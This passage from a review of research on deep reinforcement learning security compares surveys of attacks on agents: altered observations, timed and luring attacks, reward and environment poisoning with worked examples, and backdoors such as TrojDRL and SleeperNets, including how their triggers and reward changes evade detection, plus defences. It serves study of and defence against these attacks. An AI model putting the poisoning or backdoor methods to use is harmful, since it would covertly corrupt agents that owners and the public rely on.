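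Behzadan and Munir also separate an attacker's knowledge of the agent (its algorithm, parameters and reward function) from knowledge of the environment. They use "white-box" and "black-box" only for the agent, and "perfect information" and "imperfect information" for the environment. An attacker might know every parameter of the car's network and still be unable to predict the traffic, or know the road perfectly without knowing anything about the network.

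The survey's budget limits how many pixels an attacker can change and how often. Most of the early experiments measured the size of the changes by a norm instead, so their budgets are not directly comparable with a pixel count.

### Security and safe reinforcement learning

Safe reinforcement learning is meant to keep an agent from learning behaviour that breaks set criteria, such as a ban on collisions. Behzadan and Munir treat security as a separate problem because somebody may be trying to make the agent fail. They argue that an attacker who alters the sensor readings can force even a car with a provably safe policy into a collision. Suppose a proof shows that the car never moves left when another vehicle is within 20 metres. The proof holds only if the measured distance is correct. If an attacker makes 10 metres look like 30, the car can move left into the other vehicle while still following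 its policy.

Behzadan and Munir also distinguish security from adversarial reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn to compete for rewards. In security, the attacker doesn't have to be a learning agent and may, for example, be a person using a laser.

Behzadan and Munir acknowledge that the two fields overlap. They presented their crash-causing car as a safety benchmark, arguing that an opponent trying to cause accidents will find dangerous situations that random tests miss.

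### The first experiments

Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, studied a DQN that was learning to play Pong. At regular points in its training, they drew 100 random observations from its experience memory and tried to alter each one so that the network would prefer a different, randomly chosen action. They used FGSM and the Jacobian saliency map algorithm (JSMA), which selects the few pixels that most influence the output. JSMA succeeded every time. With a fixed limit on the size of the changes, FGSM's success rate fell by one per cent for every 100,000 observations of further training.

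To measure transfer, they trained a second network with a similar architecture, and more than 70% of the altered observations affected it too. The test favoured the attacker because both networks had learned from the same experience memory. In the survey, Behzadan and Munir describe an attacker who trains a separate DQN in the same environment, and that DQN would have collected different experiences. In their last experiment, an attacker altered the frames a DQN was learning from during training, and the agent kept losing.

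In the survey, Behzadan and Munir call their earlier paper the first report on deployment-time attacks. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) make the same claim for their own study, *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, and describe the earlier paper as work on interference with training. Behzadan and Munir were the first to show that altered frames could change a Q-network's choice, but they used stored frames and a network that was still learning. Huang and colleagues attacked fully trained agents throughout games and measured the loss of return.

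They trained agents on the Atari games Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. Besides DQN, they used trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) and asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C). TRPO adjusts the policy directly and limits how much each update can change it. A3C learns a policy and a value estimate from several copies of the game at once. For each game and algorithm, they trained five agents, kept up to three of the best, and averaged the return over ten runs.

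FGSM needs a gradient, which is a problem with DQN. The agent always takes the action with the highest Q-value, and most tiny changes to a frame leave that choice as it was, so the gradient is almost always zero. Huang and colleagues therefore used the softmax function to turn the Q-values into probabilities, which change smoothly:

p(a) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, a′)

The attacker uses these probabilities only to compute the alteration, and the agent goes on choosing the highest Q-value.

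They set matching limits on attackers under different norms. The input was four frames of 84 × 84 pixels, or 28,224 values between 0 and 1. At ε = 0.001, an attacker under an L∞ limit could change each value by up to 0.001. The L₁ norm is the sum of the sizes of all the changes, so the matching L₁ limit allowed a total change of about 28, enough to turn 28 black pixels white. In many cases the L∞ attack at this ε cut the return by half or more. The L₁ attack usually did the most damage. In Pong, for example, it drew a false ball below the real one.

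An 8-bit image stores each pixel as one of 256 levels, which are about 0.004 apart on this scale. A shift of 0.001 therefore disappears when the frame is saved in this format, and Huang and colleagues mention this to show how small their alterations were. The attack they tested must have changed the numbers inside the agent's software, because the shift would have been lost if the attacker could only supply 8-bit images.

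In the black-box tests, the attacker could use the game but not the target network, and trained other agents to compute the alterations. These alterations did less damage than white-box attacks, and even less if the substitute agent had learned with a different algorithm, but they could still reduce the return substantially in most games, especially at larger ε. Under the L₁ limit, even alterations computed using an agent trained with a different algorithm were nearly as effective as white-box ones for most combinations of game and algorithm. In the survey's threat model, this attacker knew little about the agent but had full access to its environment.

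### Choosing the moment

Huang and colleagues altered every frame. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, objected that this makes the attack easier to detect and is often pointless, since a wrong move in Pong does no harm while the ball is far away. A run of L steps offers 2ᴸ ways to choose when to attack, which is far too many to search, so they used a simple rule. The attacker computes

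c(s) = max π(a | s) − min π(a | s)

and attacks only when c reaches a threshold β. If the self-driving car gives keeping its lane a probability of 0.95 and moving left 0.05, c is 0.9 and a wrong action would probably be costly. On an empty road the probabilities might be equal, and c would be 0. For DQN, Lin and colleagues obtained the probabilities by softmax, as Huang and colleagues had done.

In this strategically timed attack, they used a method by Carlini and Wagner to alter the chosen frames and push the agent towards its least preferred action, limiting each alteration to an L∞ norm of 0.007. They tested DQN and A3C agents on Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Seaquest, Q*bert and Chopper Command. Attacking an average of 25% of the steps lowered the reward as much as attacking all of them.

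Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, used the agent's own estimate of future return to decide when to attack. They attacked an A3C agent playing Pong only when this estimate was above 1.4, which happened in about 120 frames per game. This was much more effective than altering every tenth frame, or about 125 per game. A limit on how often an attacker can alter frames is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the attacker can choose which ones.

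Lin and colleagues also designed an enchanting attack, which lures an agent to a particular state. The attacker first trains a model to predict future frames of the game from a sequence of actions. A planning program then samples 2,000 sequences, keeps the 400 whose predicted outcomes are closest to the target state, and draws new sequences that resemble them. After several rounds, the attacker alters the current frame so that the agent takes the first action of the best sequence. The attacker plans again after every step, in case the agent took a different action.

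To obtain target states, the attackers saved the game, played a random sequence of actions and recorded where it led. They then restored the game and tried to lure the agent there. In three of the five games, they succeeded more than 70% of the time when the target was fewer than 40 steps away. They did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where randomly appearing enemies made the predictions less accurate. They had full knowledge of the agent in every game, so imperfect information about the environment was what limited them.

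Lin and colleagues suggest that such an attack could make a self-driving car hit an obstacle. Their experiment is weak evidence for this, because the targets were random states, not disasters. They also don't report how often an agent would have ended near the target without an attack.

### Aiming for the worst action

An attack that only makes the best action less likely may cause a harmless change. Suppose the car keeps its lane with probability 0.6, slows down with probability 0.3 and moves left into another vehicle with probability 0.1. Huang and colleagues' method reduces the 0.6, and the car may simply slow down. Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, proposed minimising

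J(s) = −log π(a_w | s)

where a_w is the action with the lowest Q-value. This makes moving left more likely.

Behzadan and Munir state as a theorem that minimising J gives the optimal attack. The proof is a few lines long, because they define an attack as an alteration that makes the worst action more likely. The proof doesn't show that aiming for the worst action at every step does the most harm over a whole run.

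They tested the attack on Cart-pole, in which an agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and Mountain Car, in which it drives an underpowered car up a hill. Agents in these tasks observe a few numbers instead of an image, so the results show that attacks can work without thousands of pixels to alter. They limited the L₂ norm, or overall length, of the change. Their program tried many step lengths along the gradient and kept the one that led to the action with the lowest Q-value. Against a variant of DQN, this lowered the reward more than Huang and colleagues' attack did. An older form of Q-learning without a deep network was more resistant.

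The better objective can explain only part of the improvement, because the two objectives are equivalent in Cart-pole. The agent can only push the cart left or right, so making the better action less likely always makes the worse one more likely. The search over step lengths probably helped. Pattanaik and colleagues also tried sampling random noise many times per step and keeping the most harmful sample, and even this did more damage than Huang and colleagues' method.

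Pattanaik and colleagues then retrained agents under attack and found that the agents coped better with changes to physical properties, such as the weight of the cart or the length of the pole. Behzadan and Munir report that the retrained agents were more resistant to adversarial examples, but Pattanaik and colleagues did not present a test of this.

### What nine papers could support

The survey's table sorts attacks by phase, by white-box or black-box access, and by whether the attacker changes the observation, the state or the reward. Three of its twelve cells are empty. Several entries do not match the experiments, including the entry for *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Defence in Software-Defined Networking* (Han, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2018). That paper studies an agent that protects a computer network by isolating infected machines.

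| Work | Place in the survey's table | What the attacker did |
|---|---|---|
| Kos and Song | Training time, observation | Altered the frames shown to agents that had finished training |
| Han and colleagues | Both phases, state and reward | Falsified rewards, and reports of which machines were infected, during training |
| Clark and colleagues | Deployment time, state | Sent false ultrasonic pings to a robot's collision sensor |

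Under the survey's definitions, false infection reports and false pings are attacks on sensors, because they don't change the machines or the robot's surroundings. Moving these entries leaves six of the twelve cells empty, and the crashing car is then the only experiment in which an attacker changed the environment at deployment time. The survey labels that attack white-box in its text but black-box in its table. Black-box fits the usual definition better, because the attacking car learned by driving against its target and did not need the target's parameters.

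The nine papers gave good evidence that small changes to observations can ruin the performance of agents trained with several different algorithms. But they were a narrow sample, since five used Pong, and they could not show which of the five points of attack is the most dangerous. The table has no column for the experience memory or the actuators, and Behzadan and Munir list attacks on actuators, changes to the state during training, and attacks on confidentiality as unexplored. They also warn that the results are hard to compare because researchers measured success so differently.

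The evidence comparing algorithms was also weak. The survey presents Lin and colleagues' results as agreeing with Huang and colleagues' finding that DQN is more vulnerable than A3C. The results agree for most games but not for Pong, where Huang and colleagues found DQN especially vulnerable and Lin and colleagues found the opposite. This might be because the two studies altered the frames differently, or because Huang and colleagues had at most three agents for each game and algorithm.

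### What later surveys kept

Ilahi and colleagues called the survey a decent initial review, but objected that it did not properly cover the security of four major components: state, action, model and reward. The objection applies more to the papers the survey reviews than to its threat model. In the threat model, the environment and the sensors both concern the state, the actuators concern the action, and the reward is its own point of attack, so only the model component has no direct counterpart. Ilahi and colleagues also group by component, but use a different list of components.

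Schott and colleagues also separate the environment from the sensors, distinguishing changes to the dynamics from false observations. Experiments also remained scarce. According to *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Security with Application to Autonomous Driving* (2022), researchers had still tried only some of the known classifier attacks on reinforcement learning, partly because differences between the two make attacks hard to transfer.

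## Attacks sorted by what they change, in Ilahi et al. (2020) and Wu et al. (2025)

Ilahi et al. (2020) sorted 28 attacks by whether the attacker changes the state, the action, the reward or the model. Two years earlier, Behzadan and Munir had nine attacks to classify.

### Four targets

For the self-driving car, an attack on the state changes what the car perceives or the road around it. An attack on the action turns the wheel after the policy has chosen to go straight. An attack on the reward changes the number the car learns from, and an attack on the model alters the car's trained network or steals a copy of it. "Model" here means the trained network, but in reinforcement learning it usually means a program that predicts how the environment will respond, and Ilahi and colleagues define it that way earlier in the same survey.

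Their summary table has one row per paper. The first columns give the learning algorithm and the environment. The next four show whether the attack happens at training or deployment time and whether the attacker has white-box or black-box knowledge, and the last four show the target.

| Target | Papers with a tick | What the heading includes |
|---|---|---|
| State | 21 | Altered observations, sensors, surroundings and training data; hostile opponents |
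| Action | 3 | Altered commands to the actuators |
| Reward | 3 | Falsified rewards or costs |
| Model | 3 | Altered parameters; stolen copies of a policy |

Two papers have ticks for two targets, so the ticks add up to 30. Behzadan and Munir had listed attacks on actuators as unexplored, but the action column shows that researchers had since begun on them. One of the three papers found that an attacker who plans over several steps and saves the budget for the most damaging ones does more harm than one who minimises the reward of each step separately.

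### Where the scheme strains

The four targets match the parts of an MDP, except that the model replaces the transition probabilities. An attack that changes how the environment responds therefore has no column. For example, Rakhsha and colleagues studied an attacker who can change both rewards and transitions, but the table has a tick only for reward.

Most such attacks are filed under "state", which covers very different kinds of access. Gleave and colleagues trained opponents to defeat a victim through ordinary moves in a shared game. These opponents never tamper with the victim's input, but the survey files them under state because the victim observes their moves. It also puts poisoned training data there. Its main example is *TrojDRL* (Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, 2019), a backdoor attack that alters rewards as well as observations and, in one version, actions too. A reader who looks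 for falsified rewards in the reward column will therefore miss the backdoors. Han and colleagues' work on network defence is ticked only for reward, although the attackers also falsified reports of which machines were infected.

The model column includes both theft and tampering. In Behzadan and Munir's terms, theft violates confidentiality and tampering violates integrity. A defence against one may give no protection against the other.

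### What Wu and colleagues add

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use the same four targets and nearly the same columns. They write that they know of no earlier comprehensive review of attacks and adversarial training for deep reinforcement learning, although their reference list includes the survey by Ilahi and colleagues. They also say they summarise work published between 2021 and 2025, but according to their reference list, nine of the 24 papers in their table of attacks appeared in 2020 or earlier, and none appeared in 2025.

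Wu et al. (2025) is most useful on attacks that change rewards, for which it lists eight papers. One of the eight is not about an attack, because Ma, Sima and colleagues designed a second agent that supplies extra rewards to make learning faster. The survey's table of defences also includes a method that doesn't belong there, since it was tested only on image classifiers. That method is called "data-centric robust learning", which has the same abbreviation, DRL, as deep reinforcement learning.

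The two surveys sometimes classify the same paper differently. Ilahi and colleagues mark the attack by Rakhsha and colleagues as a white-box, training-time attack on the reward. Wu and colleagues mark it as an attack on both state and reward, and tick all four combinations of phase and knowledge. Ilahi and colleagues list the comparison of short-sighted and planning attacks on actions as white-box, while Wu and colleagues list it as black-box. The tables are useful for finding papers, but readers have to check the papers themselves to learn what an attacker needed.

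### Poisoning rewards and environments

Huang and Zhu studied an attacker who falsifies the costs that a Q-learning agent receives, which has the same effect as falsifying rewards. Ilahi and colleagues report that Huang and Zhu considered four levels of knowledge. An omniscient attacker has all the information up to a given time. A peer attacker knows what the agent knows, but not the transition probabilities. An ignorant attacker knows only the past costs, and a blind attacker knows nothing. All four attackers could lead the agent to a policy of their choice. Huang and Zhu also described a robust region, a range of false costs within which the attacker can never make the agent learn the policy the attacker wants.

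Rakhsha and colleagues study an attacker who poisons the environment by changing rewards, transitions or both. The attacker picks a target policy and looks for the smallest change that makes that policy optimal. Ilahi and colleagues report that this worked on agents that planned in the poisoned environment and on agents that learned in it step by step.

A small example shows how cheap such a change can be. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 is in state s. Action a pays 1 and leaves the agent in s. Action b pays 0 and leads to a state where every later reward is 0. Always choosing a is worth

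1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10

and choosing b is worth 0. The attacker wants the agent to choose b, and might seem to need a change of 10 to close the gap.

The one-step deviation condition gives a much smaller number. A policy π is optimal if the agent can never gain by departing from it for one step and then following it again:

Q(s, a) ≤ V(s) for every state s and action a

Here V(s) is the return from following π from state s, and Q(s, a) is the usual Q-value. It is enough to check single departures from π. If none of them brings a gain, an agent that departs several times can drop the last departure without loss, then the one before it, and so on. Discounting makes departures in the distant future negligible.

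Let r be the reward that the agent receives for a after the attack. Under the policy "always choose b", V(s) = 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0. An agent that departs once takes a, stays in s and then chooses b, so

Q(s, a) = r + 0.9 × V(s) = r + 0.9 × 0 = r

Action b is strictly better when r is below 0. The true reward is 1, so the attacker has to lower it by slightly more than 1. With a reduction of 1.01, the reward for a is −0.01, and always choosing a has a value of −0.01 / 0.1 = −0.1. This small change is enough because it would apply at every step, lowering the total value by 10.1. If b's reward is unchanged, every false reward for a above 0 lies in the robust region.

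Rewarding the agent for choosing b requires a larger change. If b gives a reward of c, then V(s) = c and Q(s, a) = 1 + 0.9c, so b is better only when c is above 10. The agent collects this reward once and then reaches the dead end, so a single reward has to outweigh the whole future value of a. Changing only the transitions between these two states would not work, because a gives a reward of 1 immediately wherever it leads, while b gives none and can at best return the agent to s one step later.

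The same reasoning applies to larger problems. The attacker lowers only the rewards of actions that the target policy never takes, which leaves V unchanged. For each such action a in state s, the attacker must lower the reward by Q(s, a) − V(s), if this is positive, plus a small margin. An attacker who doesn't know the rewards and transitions has to estimate these gaps. The attacker must also falsify the reward each time the agent tries one of these actions, though the agent will do so less and less often.

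Wu and colleagues describe several later attacks that need less control. In one, by Sarkar and colleagues, the attacker can delay or drop rewards but not invent them. Since a late reward arrives after a different action, the agent credits the wrong action. The attack reduced DQN agents to almost random play in Atari games, and a targeted version made agents take the action the attacker wanted in 75% of the chosen states. Secure timestamps on the rewards did not fully solve the problem, because an attacker could delay the whole sequence of rewards while keeping it in order.

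In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed data set of past experience, so the attacker's target does not change. Xu, Gumaste and Singh changed the rewards in such a data set to make good behaviour look bad and bad behaviour look good. The attacker did not need to know which learning algorithm the victim would use.

Other researchers have poisoned the environment's dynamics. Xu, Wang and colleagues trained an attacker on agents it could inspect, then used it against others that it couldn't inspect. In federated reinforcement learning, Ma, Rathi and Etesami found that a few malicious participants could spoil the shared policy. Researchers have also applied reward poisoning to language models trained on human preferences.

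### Backdoors in agents

Reward poisoning of this kind leaves an agent that behaves badly all the time, so its owner may notice before using it. A backdoor lets the agent perform well until a trigger appears. Kiourti and colleagues presented TrojDRL as the first such attack on deep reinforcement learning. Their trigger was a 3 × 3 pixel patch in the upper left corner of the latest game frame, and they tested the attack on six Atari games.

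They trained agents with an actor-critic algorithm related to A3C. Such an algorithm makes an action more likely when its return is higher than the average return of the actions in that state, a difference called the action's advantage. If the attacker rewarded every action when the trigger was present, the average would rise too and no action would have an advantage. The attacker therefore sets the reward to +1 when the agent takes the target action in a triggered state and to −1 when it takes any other action. These values don't stand out because they are within the games' normal range of rewards.

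Kiourti and colleagues considered two attackers. The strong one runs the training, for instance as a cloud provider, and can also override the agent's actions. This attacker forces the target action in half of the triggered states and a different action in the other half, so that the agent experiences both. The weak attacker supplies or tampers with the training environment, and has to wait for the agent to choose the target action. In a third variant, the attacker forces random actions in triggered states and always rewards them. The agent learns to act at random when it sees the trigger, so a car could steer randomly.

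Altering 20,000 of 80 million training states, the 0.025% that Ilahi and colleagues report, was enough for a targeted attack. They don't mention that the random-action variant needed more. The poisoned agents played as well as normal ones until the trigger appeared, and normally trained agents did not react to the trigger.

A trigger can be a particular sequence of moves instead of a patch. In BACKDOORL, as *PNAct* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains, an opponent makes the moves that set off the backdoor. Behzadan and Hsu put the technique to legitimate use by training policies to respond distinctively to a secret sequence of states, so that an owner could recognise a stolen copy.

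### Why fixed rewards can fail

The choice of +1 and −1 worked in Atari games, but Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024), in *SleeperNets*, proved that fixed rewards cannot work everywhere. The earlier example shows the difficulty. Suppose the attacker puts a trigger in state s and wants the agent to choose b whenever it is there. Without the trigger, the agent chooses a and s is worth 10. If the trigger is absent at the next step, the two actions have these returns in the triggered state:

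action a: −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8

action b: +1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1

The attack fails because the agent still chooses a, since the later rewards outweigh the penalty. With rewards of +c and −c, the attacker needs c > −c + 9, so c must be above 4.5. If the discount factor were 0.99, always choosing a would be worth 100 and c would have to be above 49.5.

A large enough c works in this example, but Rathbun and colleagues constructed an MDP where no value of c works. When the discount factor is above 0.5, another action in the triggered state brings a return of more than 2c, while the target action brings only c, so raising c doesn't help. In a second MDP, the agent learns to take a slow route because it collects more of the attacker's bonuses on the way. This worsens the agent's normal performance, which could reveal the backdoor.

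Their solution is to adapt the reward to whatever follows. In a triggered state, the agent receives

R′ = 1 [if it takes the target action, otherwise 0] − γV(s′)

where V(s′) is the value of the next state. The subtraction cancels the future. In the example, a now pays 0 − 9 and leads to a state whose discounted value is 9, for a return of 0. Action b pays 1, leads to nothing and has a return of 1, so the agent chooses b.

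The attacker also corrects the previous step's reward. Arriving in s is normally worth 10, but only 1 if the trigger is present. An action that led to the triggered state would look worse by 0.9 × (10 − 1) = 8.1, so the attacker adds 8.1 to its reward. With both changes, the best policy takes the target action in every triggered state and otherwise matches the best policy for the original task. The proof assumes that the trigger never occurs naturally, and the guarantee applies only if training finds the best policy.

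A real attacker doesn't know V, so in SleeperNets the attacker waits until an episode ends and estimates V for each state by adding up the discounted rewards that followed it. The attacker then alters the record before the agent learns from it. Like earlier attacks, this requires access to the machine on which the agent trains, but the attacker can use the whole episode instead of deciding at each step.

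Rathbun and colleagues tested this on agents trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that adjusts the policy in small steps. They compared it with TrojDRL and with BadRL, which uses a trained Q-network to choose states where the target action does the most harm. The table gives the average probability that the agent took the target action when the trigger was present.

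| Environment | SleeperNets | TrojDRL | BadRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway Merge (driving) | 100% | 57.2% | 0.2% |
| Safety Car (robot navigation) | 100% | 86.7% | 70.6% |
| Trade BTC (bitcoin trading) | 100% | 97.5% | 38.8% |
| Car Racing | 100% | 73.0% | 44.1% |
| Breakout (Atari) | 100% | 99.8% | 99.3% |
| Q*bert (Atari) | 100% | 98.4% | 47.2% |

The SleeperNets agents kept at least 96.5% of the normal return. TrojDRL nearly matched SleeperNets in the two Atari games, so the early results on Atari made fixed rewards look more reliable than they are. The comparison somewhat favours SleeperNets, because the TrojDRL attacker could not override actions and the BadRL attacker had a hand-made trigger instead of an optimised one. Each average covers only three training runs, and in Car Racing the results of the two older attacks varied greatly from run to run.

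The attacker needed few changes (only 0.001% of observations in Breakout) because the attack paused whenever its success rate reached 100%. But the changes to the rewards can be very large. In the example, a reward of −9 would stand out in a task where rewards are otherwise 0 or 1. Rathbun and colleagues acknowledge that a defender could look for such outliers.

### Better triggers and attacks without rewards

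Later work has made the trigger more effective. In *TooBadRL*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) choose when to introduce the trigger, which entry of the observation to change, and what value to give that entry. In the robot task Hopper, an attack from the start of training quickly produced a working backdoor, but the agent never learned to hop. They therefore wait to introduce the trigger until a statistical test detects no further improvement in normal performance. They then use Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among members of a team, to find the entry that most influences the policy, and gradients to find the value that makes the target action most likely.

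With PPO, the success rate was 99.9% on Acrobot, in which an agent swings up a two-part pendulum, and 98.3% on Hopper, with little loss of normal performance. To compute the gradients, the attacker needs the policy or a good substitute, which is hard to reconcile with a threat model in which the attacker doesn't know the network's structure.

Guo and colleagues attacked safe reinforcement learning, in which an agent receives a cost for dangerous behaviour as well as a reward, and must keep the total cost below a limit. They train a safe policy that respects the limit and an unsafe one that ignores it, then train the victim to imitate the unsafe policy when it sees the trigger and the safe one otherwise. When triggered, a car with this backdoor still reaches its destination, but drives through a hazard on the way. Its reward does not fall, so an owner who monitors only the reward would not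 notice the attack. The attacker must control the training, as a contractor or the publisher of a ready-made policy would. The attack does not fit any of the four targets well, because it works through the training objective.

In behavioural cloning, a policy learns without rewards by imitating recorded demonstrations, so an attacker can poison only the data. Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, added a red patch of 3 × 3 pixels to some of the frames in which a demonstrator in a car-racing game pressed the accelerator. They didn't change the recorded actions, so each poisoned example still showed a correct decision. Altering 5% of the acceleration frames, or 2.31% of the data set, gave the attacker almost complete control. In a test with ten training runs, the poisoned policy accelerated in 96% of the frames with the patch, compared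 with 31% for a policy trained on clean data. Without the patch, the poisoned policy scored 839 on average, compared with 841 for the clean policy.

They then limited the attacker to 100 uses of the trigger per race. Using it at random moments lowered the average score only from 833 to 795. When the attacker waited until the policy gave a probability near 1 to some action other than accelerating, the average fell to −4,732. Lin and colleagues time their attack in much the same way.

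### Defences against poisoning

Wu and colleagues divide defences into five classes. Ilahi and colleagues have the same five, except that they call competitive training "game-theoretic".

| Class | What the defender does | Weakness according to Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Trains the agent under attack | Expensive, and often fails against new attacks |
| Competitive training | Trains the agent against a second agent that learns to disturb it | May not converge in large tasks |
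| Robust learning | Allows for noise or worst-case conditions during training | None named in their comparison |
| Adversarial detection | Watches observations or actions for signs of an attack | May miss well-hidden attacks |
| Defensive distillation | Trains a second network to imitate the first one's outputs | Less effective against large changes |

Most of these methods protect a trained agent from false observations. Ilahi and colleagues define robust learning as protection against attacks during training, but only two of the methods they list under it deal with falsified rewards. Neither survey's table of defences includes a defence against backdoors. Wu and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Banihashem and colleagues that is entirely about defending against reward poisoning, but only to support a remark that rewards can be wrong.

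One of the two defences against falsified rewards, by Wang, Liu and Li, corrects the rewards statistically. Suppose that rewards are 0 or 1 and that an attacker flips 10% of them at random. The agent replaces every 1 it receives with 1.125 and every 0 with −0.125. When the true reward is 1, the replacements average 0.9 × 1.125 − 0.1 × 0.125 = 1, and when it is 0, they average 0.1 × 1.125 − 0.9 × 0.125 = 0. Ilahi and colleagues report that the method raised the average reward of PPO agents by 67.5% at an error rate of 10%, and by 46.7% at 30%.

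The agent must know or estimate how often rewards are false, which is possible when errors are random. But an attacker can falsify every reward for one action, as in the example with a and b, so that the agent never sees the true reward. The other method, by Kumar and colleagues, uses a neural network to estimate the true reward and filter out rewards that don't match the estimate. The agent began to learn from the false rewards once they made up more than half of the total.

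Agents can sometimes recover from poisoned observations by themselves. In experiments by Behzadan and Hsu, an agent learning to balance a pole recovered when the attacker altered 20% or 40% of its observations, but not 80% or more. It is less clear which kind of exploration helps agents resist attacks. Ilahi and colleagues describe one paper by Behzadan and Munir in which agents that sometimes act at random resisted training-time attacks better than agents that explore by adding noise to their network's parameters. The survey also describes a second paper by Behzadan and Munir with the opposite result, but doesn't discuss the conflict.

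Backdoors are harder to deal with. Kiourti and colleagues found that existing methods for finding backdoors in classifiers did not work on their agents. Those methods assume the network assigns inputs to classes, which is often not true of a policy. Li and colleagues report that their optimised triggers also resist common detection and removal methods. Looking for outliers in the rewards might reveal SleeperNets, but not TrojDRL, whose false rewards stay within the normal range, or poisoned demonstrations, which contain no rewards.

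Networks trained for a long time tend to lose their ability to learn, and developers counter this with techniques such as limiting the size of the parameters or resetting inactive neurons. In *Angel or Demon*, Ma, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked whether these techniques might weaken backdoors by accident. They tested seven techniques and several combinations against four backdoor attacks, including TrojDRL, BadRL and SleeperNets, in 14,664 training runs.

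The techniques had little effect on backdoors that an attacker planted during the original training. They had more effect when the attacker downloaded a finished agent, added a backdoor through further training and published it again. Most of them then weakened the backdoor, but they also made the agent perform worse. Limiting the size of the parameters lowered the attack's success by an average of 17% and normal performance by 20%. One technique, sharpness-aware minimisation, made the attacks more successful. It guides training towards parameters that can change slightly without much effect on the agent's error, which also makes a backdoor harder to remove. In robot tasks it raised the attacks' success rate from 18% to 33%, and one combination of techniques raised it to 42%.

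These rates are all far below the 100% that Rathbun and colleagues reported in each of their six environments. The tasks and the ways of planting the backdoor differed, so success rates from one set of experiments are a poor guide to those in another.

Ma and colleagues also found a possible warning sign. During training with a backdoor, the sharpness of the loss (how strongly the agent's error reacts to small changes in its parameters) varied over a range more than seven times as wide as in normal training. Someone training an agent could monitor sharpness without knowing what the trigger looks like. But a user who downloads a finished agent has no training record to check, and an attacker who knows about the test could try to keep the sharpness low.

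## Deployment-time attacks and adversarial training, in Schott et al. (2024)

Attacks that change how the environment responds are one of the two main classes in the survey by Schott and colleagues, whereas Ilahi and colleagues had no column for them. The survey by Schott and colleagues first appeared in 2024, and its current version cites work from 2026. It is the most formal of the surveys and treats attacks mainly as a way to train agents to withstand them.

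### Perturbing and altering

Schott and colleagues distinguish "perturb" from "alter". An attacker perturbs an element of a single transition, such as the observation x or the action a at one moment. The perturbation alters a component of the agent's POMDP, such as the observation function O or the transition function T. For example, if a car's camera sometimes delivers false images, each false image is a perturbed observation, and the car's observation function has been altered.

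An attacker can perturb five elements. The examples for the last four are based on the survey's examples of a self-driving car changing lanes or steering.

| Element | What happens | What the car knows when it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | The sensors miss a vehicle in the left lane, and the traffic stays as it was | A false picture of the traffic |
| Action | The car chooses a steering angle, and the wheels turn to a slightly different one | The true traffic, but not what the wheels will do |
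| Current state | Nearby vehicles change position after the car has decided and before it moves | The traffic as it was before the change |
| Transition | A vehicle in the left lane speeds up while the car is moving across | The true starting positions, but not how the other drivers will behave |
| Next state | The car finishes its move, and then the vehicles around it change position | The true traffic, because it sees the new positions before it decides again |

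Only a perturbed observation alters O. The other four alter T, because T covers everything that happens between the agent's decision and the situation it faces next. If an attacker replaces the chosen action a with another action ã, the agent in effect lives in an environment with the transition function

T̃(s′ | s, a) = Σ P(ã | s, a) · T(s′ | s, ã)

where the sum is over the actions the attacker might substitute. Suppose "keep lane" normally leaves the car in its lane every time, and the attacker turns one such command in five into a move to the left. The probability of ending up in the left lane after choosing "keep lane" is then 0.2. A patch of ice could produce the same figure, and the car's experience would be the same in both cases. This is why training against attacks on the dynamics can also prepare an agent for ordinary differences between a simulator and the real world.

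The five elements differ in how easily a researcher can perturb them. Observations and actions are lists of numbers passed between programs, so a researcher can change them in any environment. Perturbing the other three requires a simulator with "levers", such as the positions or speeds of other vehicles. Attacks on actions also have more limited effects, since someone who controls the car's steering can't make the lorry ahead brake.

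In this scheme, the laser clearly perturbs the observation, the hijacked steering wheel perturbs the action, and the car that brakes hard in front perturbs the transition. But "dynamics" still combines the last two, which need very different access. An attacker has to break into the car's systems to hijack the steering, but only needs to drive another car to brake in front of it.

### Planning for the worst case

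Schott and colleagues define a robust policy with a max-min objective:

π* = arg max_π min_{Φ ∈ U} E[R]

Here R is the return, and U is the uncertainty set, which contains the possible distributions Φ of changes to the environment. The minimum is a policy's expected return under the worst distribution in U, and π* is the policy that maximizes this minimum.

Searching all of U is rarely feasible, so developers usually train an attacker ξ together with the agent:

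π* = arg max_π E[R | π, ξ*], where ξ* = arg min_ξ Δ(ξ, π)

The attacker minimises Δ and perturbs only situations that the agent reaches, which saves a lot of work. The two problems match only if Δ is the agent's own return and the attacker finds the true minimum. If the attacker misses that minimum, the agent trains against something milder than the worst case.

Theorists often make U easier to handle by assuming rectangularity, which means that the attacker can choose the change for each pair of state and action independently of all the others. The worst case then splits into separate small problems:

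V(s) = max_a min_{T ∈ U(s,a)} Σ T(s′ | s, a) · [ R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ]

For small problems, a program can solve this by repeated updates, much as it would solve an ordinary MDP. But the assumption can be unrealistic. A loaded van takes longer to brake than an empty one, and wind pushes an empty van aside more easily. A real van has one weight at a time, but a rectangular attacker can make it heavy whenever it brakes and light whenever the wind blows, so the resulting policy guards against a combination of behaviours that no real van could have.

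A very large U causes another problem. Schott and colleagues write that a policy which must work equally well in any possible environment ends up choosing every action with equal probability. For example, suppose one of two lanes is blocked, the car can't see which, and its reward is 1 if it gets through and 0 otherwise. If it keeps its lane with probability p, its expected reward is p when the other lane is blocked and 1 − p when its own is. The worst-case reward is the smaller of these, which is highest at p = 0.5. If the car's own lane is clear 99% of the time, always keeping to it gives an average reward of 0.99, while the robust policy gives only 0.5.

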